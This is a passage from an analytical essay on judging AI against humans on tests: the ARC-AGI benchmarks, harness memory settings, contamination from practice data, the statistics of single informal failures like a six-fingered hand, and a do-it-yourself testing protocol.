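0 0 0    0 0 0     0 3 0    3 3 3     0 0 0    ? ? ?
2 0 0 →  2 2 2     0 0 0 →  0 0 0     0 0 0 →  ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 4    ? ? ?
```

Several rules would fit Example 1, such as filling the coloured cell's row, drawing a line to the right of the cell or painting the middle row red. Of these, only filling the row also fits Example 2, so the answer is a yellow bottom row. Real grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. Random guessing is very unlikely to work, since even this 3-by-3 answer has a billion possibilities.

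The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarises the reasons for this design. A program can become superhuman at Go through enormous amounts of practice, but that is little evidence of how quickly it would learn another game. Chollet therefore wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how skilled it already is. The puzzles assume only "core knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea of an object, and each has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

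This controls what knowledge a puzzle requires, but solvers can still differ in what they already know. For example, someone who has done a thousand ARC puzzles knows what kinds of rule their designers like.

### Hidden puzzles and human scores

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded in 2024, divides its tests into three sets. Anyone can download the public set and train on it. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, so it has to send those puzzles to the companies' servers. The companies agree not to keep them, but ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that some may leak over time. The private set, which very few people can access, is used for the final ranking in an annual contest.

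| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Grid puzzles | Grid puzzles that combine several steps or rules | Games without instructions |
| People tested | 2 | More than 400, with 2 to 10 per puzzle | 486, with about 10 per game |
| Human result | 97% and 98% | People can solve every puzzle | At least two people finished each game |
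| Typical time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 7.4 minutes |

The two ARC-AGI-1 scores, from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), are for individual people. For the later versions, ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100%, but that figure is a group's combined result, and a typical person would score lower.

Human testing also influenced which games went into ARC-AGI-3. Testers tried 414 candidates, and the final sets contain 135 games. A game qualified only if at least two people finished it. This rule favors people in the selection, though a game could still qualify if most of its testers failed.

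### Practising for the puzzles

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. The programmer had built information about the puzzle format into the program, whereas later systems got much of this information from training.

According to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024), OpenAI trained its o3 model on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, and in December 2024 the model scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

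Synthetic puzzles provide far more practice. A program could make thousands of puzzles from the worked example by changing the grid's size and colours, or by filling columns and diagonals instead of rows. A language model can also invent puzzles and solve them. Its developers keep the solutions that a checking program confirms, train the model on the reasoning that led to them and repeat the process. The *ARC-AGI-3* report estimates that this could produce millions of puzzles.

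A system can also adapt to each puzzle during the test through test-time training. It makes altered copies of the puzzle's own examples, for instance by swapping colours or rotating all the grids the same way, and trains briefly on them before answering. This method reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 set in 2024. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 contest, which used the harder ARC-AGI-2, with a score of 24.03% by combining synthetic puzzles with test-time training.

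Test-time training is fairly easy to defend in a comparison with people because it uses only the examples that a person also sees. A machine trained on synthetic puzzles, however, has experience that the untrained human testers did not have.

A few systems can solve some ARC puzzles with much less practice. CompressARC learns from one puzzle at a time, with no earlier training or outside data. It solved 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on the public training puzzles and the examples in the test puzzles. The network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Both systems are tiny, so their low scores on ARC-AGI-2 could reflect their size as well as their lack of practice.

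### Does a practised score count?

ARC Prize believes that leading models have had this kind of practice, whether or not their makers intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt did not mention ARC or include a key matching numbers to colours, yet the model's reasoning used ARC's numbering, referring to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

This is good evidence of domain contamination. The numbering appears in public ARC data and code, so the model could have learned it without seeing any hidden puzzles. The remark also doesn't show how much the practice helped, or whether Google trained the model on synthetic puzzles.

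The *ARC-AGI-3* report warns that training on enough similar puzzles could reduce or even remove the need to adapt during the test. This fits the results better than the report's claim elsewhere that no prior knowledge or previously learned heuristics help with ARC-AGI-1.

Even so, ARC Prize argues that reasoning models' scores partly reflect a real ability to handle new problems, because language models without step-by-step reasoning still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 despite their huge training sets. It thinks reasoning models can adapt, but only to puzzles fairly similar to those they were trained on.

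Vakde is stricter, considers ARC unsolved as a test of learning from little data, and does not count language models or anything trained on large amounts of synthetic data. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports a similar objection to a system by the company Poetiq. The system has a language model write, run and correct a program for each puzzle. An observer pointed out that this method was specific to ARC and might not transfer to real applications. Poetiq replied that the ARC solver was specialised but that the broader system behind it was for general use.

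A high score on hidden puzzles shows that a system can solve new puzzles of this type, not just recall answers. It doesn't show how efficiently the system learned to solve them, which is what Chollet set out to measure. Researchers could learn more about this efficiency by training two copies of a model, one with synthetic ARC puzzles and one without, and comparing their scores. They could also check whether a solver does worse on hidden puzzles that are less like its practice puzzles.

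### The 2026 contest

In the contest that ended in late 2026, the best entry scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, compared with 24.03% the year before. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won and that four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. The set has about 120 puzzles, so the winning score has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Picking the best of thousands of teams also inflates the score slightly, but neither effect could explain a rise of 67 points.

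The contest's rules required programs to run offline on limited hardware, so they couldn't look up answers or call on a larger commercial model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. The entry used an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest graphics chips. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and a further step inspected and revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training.

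ARC-AGI-2 was meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, but it is no longer hard for machines. The machine score of 91.25% has no matching human score, because the 100% reported for people is a group result rather than any one person's score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the examples with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

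The score depends on how many actions a player takes, compared with people who had never seen the game. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine finishes it in *a*, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. A machine that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. Level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 has three times the weight, and so on.

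Suppose a machine completes three of a game's six levels, with level scores of 100%, 25% and 25%. The weights of all six levels add up to 21, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 21, or about 11%. The machine finished half the levels, one of them as efficiently as people, but a reader could easily take an 11% score to mean that it hardly understood the game.

People don't score 100% on this scale either. About half of those who complete a level use more actions than the median, and those who give up get nothing for the remaining levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

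When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that figure "scandalous" for a model that could refute mathematical conjectures.

### Two settings

OpenAI's researchers also found the score puzzling, since GPT-5.6 Sol had finished much longer commercial games. They suspected the harness, the software around a model during a test, which decides what the model sees, remembers and may do. ARC Prize's harness had two features that limited the model's memory:

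- It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the plans and thinking behind them.
- When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so this didn't take many moves.

OpenAI's version kept the earlier reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the start. GPT-5.6 Sol no longer had to work out the game from scratch before each move. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

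The official 7.8% came from the semi-private games, so it can't be compared directly with the 38.3%. It is also unclear which set is harder, because the *ARC-AGI-3* report says the public games are easier and ARC Prize's testing policy says they are harder.

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

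ARC Prize now reports two scores, one with its standard harness and one with a "provider adapter". The harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapter uses the memory features supplied by the model's own company. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave that model's best scores on the semi-private games as 62.7% with the harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Faisal reports the December figures.

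| Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | – |

The choice of harness matters most when a model does little reasoning before each move. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with no reasoning, 17.5% at the low setting and 62.7% at the maximum. Chance may partly explain the odd drop between no reasoning and the low setting, since ARC Prize runs each test only once.

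Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects to a widely shared comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% because the two models used different harnesses. The objection is correct, but the headline overstates it, since GPT-6 Astra still leads by 55 points (62.7% to 7.8%) when both models use the standard harness. Changing GPT-6 Astra's harness adds another 37 points. The model and its memory both affect the score, so neither figure alone measures the model.

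### The case for each harness

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness treats all models alike and doesn't reward clever engineering by people. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to new games, and that models weren't held back by how they receive the screen and send their moves.

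The first conclusion is reasonable, though two games are limited evidence. The second is incomplete. The Duke harness let the model search its own history with code, so the jump to 97.1% could equally mean that the lack of memory was a serious obstacle, at least in that game.

Harnesses built with knowledge of the games can inflate scores. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99%. But anyone can study the public games in advance, and the researchers used the stronger model to rerun games with low scores, then kept the better result. ARC Prize itself released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

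The provider's features are different because they weren't made for these games. OpenAI argues that its models learned to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and that its customers use them that way. A test that removes this access measures the model under conditions it wasn't trained or sold for. But outsiders can't see what the stored reasoning contains, and the features differ between companies. The standard scores are better for comparing how well different companies' models cope with the same limited interface, and the higher scores are better for judging whether a machine can learn these games.

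### Which is closer to a human player?

The provider's features match human memory more closely than the standard harness does. A person who plays for eight minutes remembers why they pressed a key a moment ago, but a model in the standard harness loses its reasoning after every move and has to rely on its own notes.

Researchers could test people in that condition by having a different person make each move, with only the current screen, the record of moves and the previous players' notes. This would apply Firestone's second remedy, limiting people as the machine is limited. If these teams also scored far below ordinary players, the standard harness would be a severe handicap for anyone. If they did well, the models' lower scores would point to a weakness in taking or using notes.

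The match between people and models is imperfect because a model can reread an exact record of thousands of cells, which no person could remember, and people in ARC Prize's tests had no scratch pad. They also had no way to run code. Both of ARC Prize's official harnesses leave out code tools by default, so in that respect either one gives a fairer comparison than the more elaborate systems.

Neither harness removes the difference in how people and models see the games. People see a coloured picture in which a shape stands out at once, whereas the tested models receive the screen as text, one symbol per cell. *DiG-bench* (2026) examined how much this matters with five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer had an advantage in the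 number of steps.

This suggests that the models struggled in March more with the grids than with discovering rules. But some of the original logic is spatial and was lost in the translation. Short strings also take up much less of a model's memory than 4,096 cells per move, so the experiment can't show whether the models had trouble perceiving the grids or remembering them. Showing models the same games as pictures, with their memory intact, would help distinguish the two. In a mid-2026 contest, Tufa Labs built an entry that could use images as well as text and credited its gains partly to that, according to ARC Prize.

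Counting only moves in the game favours machines in one respect, because a model can think for any length of time before each move without penalty. For people, pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking. ARC Prize paid its testers $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for using few actions. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, but people might have used fewer if they had been trying to.

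The "first-time" human players were new to each game but not to games in general. The designers avoided numbers, letters and familiar symbols, but one of the public games gives the player three lives, an idea that anyone who has played video games will recognise. Language models have also been trained on a great deal of text about games, and outsiders can't check whether the newest models were trained on imitations of ARC-AGI-3 after its release. ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

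### Which claims about a gap survive

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compared the many people who completed the games with the best system in an early trial, which scored 12.58%. It concluded that AI systems lacked a central part of human intelligence, the ability to learn on their own. That no longer holds as a general claim, because GPT-6 Astra later worked out the rules and goals of hidden games without instructions, in fewer actions than most people who finished them.

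ARC Prize has given up its prediction that machines might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. It now reports that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game behaves.

Part of the gap between the "scandalous" 7.8% and the human 100% came from the harness, and part came from using a baseline that the average person doesn't reach. But even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, below the average tester's estimated 48%. There was probably a real gap in July, though much smaller than the official one, and newer models had closed it by September.

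Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% with only its own notes, so a model can do well in that condition, but GPT-6.2 Astra falls 30 points below its standard score and Gemini 4 Argon falls 48 points below. Without human scores in the same condition, it is unclear whether these drops reflect a difference between people and machines.

People and machines still differ in cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt plus any bonus. Computing prices change quickly, so this gap may not last.

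The claim that people learn new skills from less experience also hasn't been refuted, but these tests no longer provide much evidence for it. A system that has practised on millions of puzzles and a person with decades of ordinary life can both solve a new puzzle, and we can't tell from their scores how well either would do with the other's experience. ARC Prize is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new combinations of known ones. The same problem will arise once developers can generate practice tasks for it.

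## What a single informal test can show

ARC's contests use dozens or hundreds of puzzles, but many public claims about what machines can't do rest on a single picture. Someone shows a model an odd image, the model gets it wrong, and the person posts a screenshot of the answer as proof that such models can't see or can't think.

The screenshot proves that this system failed on this picture with this prompt. That refutes any claim that the system never fails, and it may be a good reason to keep the system away from work that allows no mistakes. But a different prompt might have led to a different answer. *EYE-Q* (Najar, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) tested six VLMs on 1,343 picture puzzles, each of which hints at a word or phrase. Average accuracy was 11.5% when the prompt gave only the length of the answer, 15.6% when the models could make up to two more guesses, and 18.1% when the prompt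 revealed a quarter of the letters. Extra guesses and letters make a puzzle easier, so the higher figures don't correct the lower one, but they do show that the models could solve some of the puzzles they first failed when given this help.

### A hand with six fingers

In one informal test, a model has to say how many fingers are in a picture that looks like a hand emoji but has five fingers and a thumb. According to the AGI Friday newsletter post *Fable Falls On Its Face*, the picture fooled three leading models in August 2025. The author tried the test again about a year later, and then a reader and the author repeated it in the comments.

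| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| August 2025: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 | All wrong |
| A year later, as the post reports | GPT and Gemini right, Claude Fable 5 wrong |
| A reader, with Fable 5 at every effort setting | Right every time |
| The author, with a new conversation for each try | Claude Opus right 4 times out of 4; Fable, Sonnet and Haiku each wrong 3 out of 3 |
| The author, with all the Claude models in one long conversation | Fable wrong 5 out of 5, Sonnet 2 out of 2, Opus 1 out of 1; Haiku right once in 3 |
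| The author, with GPT's Sol model | Wrong at first, then right when told to count systematically, 3 times out of 3 |

The post treats Fable's mistake as a sign that the model is still inferior to people, but by the end of the comments it was no longer clear that Fable usually made the mistake. AGI Friday was "baffled" by the conflict with the reader's results, and nobody found the cause. The two tests may have used different copies of the picture, wording or settings. If so, AGI Friday's repeated tries may have reproduced a quirk of one set-up.

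Opus was right in all four new conversations but wrong in the long one, where it could read Fable's wrong answers above its own. Attempts within one conversation are therefore not independent, and ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

The same post describes how Fable failed to explain a joke that depends on 0! (zero factorial) being equal to 1. The joke had confused the author too, and the reader who repeated the test admitted to not getting it either. If neither had said so, Fable's failure would have looked like another example of machines being unable to do something people find obvious.

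### How much a few failures can tell

Suppose a model's true success rate on a picture is *p* and its tries are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest success rate that is still compatible with *n* failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Failures in a row | The true success rate could still be as high as |
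|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Fable's three failures in new conversations are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, and Opus's four successes with a rate as low as 47%. Comparing the two results is more informative than either alone. If the models had the same success rate, the chance that all four successes in seven tries would be Opus's is only 1 in 35, so they probably did differ on this picture, at least on the author's computer.

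A tester learns little about other pictures by repeating the same one. Suppose a model always solves half of all unusual pictures and never solves the other half. Twenty tries on one picture will produce either 20 successes or none, so the tester will conclude that the model can solve all such pictures or none of them. One try on each of 20 pictures will produce about 10 successes, which matches the model's true success rate.

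Poehnelt's *miko bench* shows how misleading a single test subject can be. Poehnelt asked 65 models to name the breeds in one mixed-breed dog's ancestry. Google's Gemini models took the first three places, but their entire lead came from a tendency to guess American Pit Bull Terrier, which no other company's models shared. The dog happens to be 9.4% pit bull. With a different dog, the same tendency could have lost them the lead.

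### From a failure to a missing capability

The people who post failures usually care less about the success rate than about its cause. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of failing without the capability / chance of failing with it)

In an invented example, a system that lacks the capability fails an odd picture 95% of the time, and one that has it but has little experience of such pictures fails 60% of the time. If both explanations seem equally likely before the test, one failure multiplies the odds that the system lacks the capability by 95/60, or about 1.6, which raises the probability from 50% to 61%.

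Now suppose the system has had as much relevant experience as a person, and that a capable system with that experience fails only 10% of the time. A single failure then multiplies the odds that the system lacks the ability by 95/10, or 9.5, and raises the probability to about 90%. Without the control for experience, it would take five independent failures on different pictures to reach the same confidence.

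The calculation assumes that the extra experience doesn't help a system that lacks the capability. But such a system might learn a shortcut from it, as BagNet-33 did with the loose ends of lines. If that lowered the system's failure rate from 95% to 50%, the probability that it lacks the capability would be 83% after one failure, instead of 90%.

A success in the uncontrolled test would be more informative than a failure. The inexperienced but capable system succeeds 40% of the time and the incapable one 5%, so one success favours capability by 8 to 1, provided the model hadn't already seen the answer.

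Some people think a failure can reveal a deeper problem even if experience would fix it. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes several simple tasks, including a sliding puzzle, that leading models of early 2025 got wrong. According to the essay, models trained on these tasks would have "no difficulty at all with them". The concern is that if everything else the models learned doesn't carry over to such simple tasks, their architecture may be unable to handle any new kind of reasoning.

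This argument is harder to dismiss, because people often manage without specific practice, while in the distortion experiments, what CNNs learned from one kind of noise helped them very little with another. But a handful of failures, noticed because they were surprising, can't support a conclusion about "any" new reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games are strong evidence against that conclusion. The failures better support the modest claim that those models' abilities carried over unevenly.

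### A failure traced to its training examples

Outsiders can rarely find out why a commercial model failed at a simple task. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built a model small enough to explain. It plays the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4-by-4 grid until they are in order. The model receives the starting board as a list of 16 symbols and predicts one move after another, as a language model predicts words.

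Bhatia generated a million random starting boards, solved them with a program and trained the model on the solutions. The model failed on only two of 3,000 new random boards. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move from finished. It made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It was highly confident in its first wrong moves, giving them a probability of more than 97%.

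This happened because of how Bhatia chose the training boards. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none. The easy position did occur in training, because every solution passes through a board one move from the end, but only after a long list of moves. Starting from a nearly finished board was therefore OOD for this model, though it is the first thing a person would learn to solve.

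The model solves 99.9% of random sliding puzzles, but readers who had seen only its failure on the almost-solved board would have concluded that it couldn't do sliding puzzles. The failure supports the narrower conclusion that the model had not learned the goal of the game in a form that works from any position, as a person who understands what "in order" means has. One could test whether the design can learn this by adding some easy boards to the training data and testing on different easy boards.

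### Which failures people get to see

Suppose a model gets 95% of odd pictures right and 100 people each try a different one. On average, five will see a failure. If only those five post screenshots, readers see five failures and no successes. If the model got only half the pictures right, readers would see more failures but still no successes. A posted failure is therefore almost no evidence about the success rate unless the poster also reports how many pictures they tried. One person who keeps trying pictures and posts only the failures can produce the same effect, since 20 tries with the 95% model have a 64% chance of including at least one failure.

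Researchers also collect failures on purpose. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports on a contest with $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Such a contest is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how common they are.

The contest accompanies a benchmark by Google researchers, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark contains 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill but change the objects, wording or layout. More than half of the questions include an image. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

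Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to have "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions. The selection is less unfair to the 16 of the 18 tested models that came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions. But models tend to fail on the same items, so questions that older models failed are probably harder than average for the newer ones too.

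### People on the same exam

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Four people answered each of the 315 candidate questions, working alone with pen and paper, and averaged 80.3%. The researchers then removed every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with ambiguous or faulty ones. People averaged 90.8% on the 136 that remained.

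This selection favours people, yet 12 of the 18 models scored higher than people did. The comparison is rough because the models' averages include the variants, which people never saw, although variants were about as hard as originals for the 12 best models. Still, a reader shown one of these questions with a model's silly answer would be unlikely to guess that a typical person does worse on the set. Some of the human mistakes were just as silly. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty.

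The benchmark's main score is much stricter. Each model answered every question six times. A family's score is the probability that, if four of the six answers to each of its four questions were drawn at random, all of them would be right. If a model gets 23 of the 24 answers right, the question with the mistake contributes a factor of C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, so the family scores 33%. On this measure, the five best models averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%.

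There is no human score to compare with that 86%, because each person answered each question only once. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row right 21% of the time. Real people's mistakes would cluster on certain questions, so they would probably do better than that, but nobody has measured this. The strict score is useful to anyone who needs a reliable system, but it is not evidence that people are more reliable.

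### What variants add

A model that lacks an ability should fail on all four questions in a family. But among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had mistakes on exactly one question, while the model answered the other three correctly all six times. Someone who posted only the failed question would have blamed the lack of an ability that the model had used on the other three.

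Repeating a question provides less information than changing it, at least for the best models. GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of single answers wrong, and on 2.1% of questions it would fail four times in a row, so when it fails a question once, it nearly always fails it again. That failure is little evidence of how it will do on a different question.

Different models also tend to fail on the same variant within a family. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong. Of the 108 answers to it, 78 were wrong, while the other three variants together produced 11 wrong answers. Something about that picture is evidently hard for machines, and it may be hard for people too, but no human participant had to solve it. The researchers did check it for ambiguity, but checking a question with the answer at hand is easier than solving it.

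The questions that were hard for people differed markedly from those that were hard for models. People did best on visual questions (84%) and worst on those about arithmetic and procedures (76%), while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). Mistakes in seeing accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and more reasoning hardly helped. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort lowered its strict score by 42 points on mathematical questions and by 3 on visual ones.

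The candidate questions were chosen to defeat models, so only the order of the categories means much. That order is good evidence that vision is a relative weakness of current models, but it can't show whether design or training is the cause.

### After a test becomes famous

In October 2012, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote about a photograph of Barack Obama playfully putting a toe on a scale. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) recounts that he used it to show how much a computer would need to know to understand a picture, and concluded that the field was "really, really far away". People have discussed the photograph online ever since, so a model that explains the joke today may have worked it out from the image or may be drawing on an explanation in its training data.

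Publishing a test mainly makes a success less informative. A failure may become more informative, because the model could have been trained on the test and still fails it. The six-fingered hand had been public for a year when GPT and Gemini first got it right, and extra fingers had become well known as a flaw of AI-generated images. One reader's transcript shows Claude Opus 5 counting six digits and then remarking that the extra one looked like a typical AI mistake. Knowing about that flaw may have helped it count correctly.

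Reusing old items is still a good way to track performance if the rules stay the same. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) gave ChatGPT three chances to draw each of a set of odd scenes. It failed on 11 scenes in November 2024 and on four of those 11 in July 2025. The newer system was clearly better at these drawings, but finding out whether it was better at odd scenes in general would require testing it on unpublished ones.

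The best-known informal test of this kind also involves drawing. For years the programmer Simon Willison has asked each new model to write the code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argues that a company that trained a model for the test would get caught, because the model would be much worse at drawing other animals on other vehicles.

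Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran that check for about $80. Seven models each drew 48 combinations of animal and vehicle three times, for 1,008 drawings in total, and another model rated them from 1 to 5. Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd out of 48. Because some combinations are harder than others, Castillo also used each model's other drawings to estimate how well it should have drawn a pelican on a bicycle. None did significantly better than expected.

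The margin of error was about 0.6 points either way, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed. Castillo also points out that the method can't detect whether a company trained its model on such drawings in general, since that would raise all 48 scores together. Like the altered test items of Park and colleagues, the check can detect sample contamination but misses most domain contamination.

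Keeping questions secret helps for longer. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and held back 432. For a test that is already public, the no-image and training-cutoff checks can give some further clues.

### A test for one afternoon

A person without special equipment can gather much better evidence than a single screenshot. Suppose someone claims that a certain model can't count the fingers on an unusual hand.

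1. Write down a prediction before testing anything, such as "the model will miscount at least seven of the ten odd hands and at most one of the ten rakes". Decide how to score vague answers, and whether a thumb counts as a finger.
2. Draw ten new hands with the wrong number of fingers, some with four and some with six or seven. Don't copy them from the web or post them.
3. Draw a variant of each, in a different pose and with a different number of fingers.
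4. Add two familiar controls for each odd hand: an ordinary hand in the same style, and a rake with as many teeth as the odd hand has fingers.
5. Show the model each of the 40 pictures three times, always with the same question and in a new conversation. At half a minute per answer, this takes an hour.
6. Ask five people to count the same pictures, on their own and without hints. Give them the same question, and note how long they take.
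7. Report every result, including the pictures that turned out to be boring.

The controls help to separate explanations that a single odd picture leaves mixed up.

| Odd hands | Ordinary hands | Rakes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The model expects five fingers |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | It has trouble counting or seeing thin shapes in these drawings |
| Right | Wrong | Right | It expects a trick |
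| Wrong for people too | Right | Right | The odd drawings are unclear |

Each picture should count once, for instance by using the majority of its three answers. Otherwise 30 answers about ten hands will look like 30 pieces of evidence. If the model gets all ten odd hands wrong, its true success rate on hands like these could still be as high as 26%. If it gets all ten right, the rate could be as low as 74%. A test of this size can reveal a large difference between the model and the five people, but not a small one. The variants show whether the model fails only on one drawing or on the whole idea behind it, but a hand and its variant are too alike to count as two independent pictures.

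The tester can't retrain a commercial model, but can roughly control for experience by repeating the test and starting each conversation with three other odd hands and their correct counts. If the score rises sharply, the model could do the task but needed either practice or a warning that hands may be unusual. Starting instead with three ordinary hands and that warning would help to tell which. If the score stays low, the cause is still unclear, because three examples are a poor substitute for training.

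Keeping half of the drawings offline is worthwhile because the tester can then try the next model on both halves. If the model does well only on the published half, it has probably seen those drawings before.
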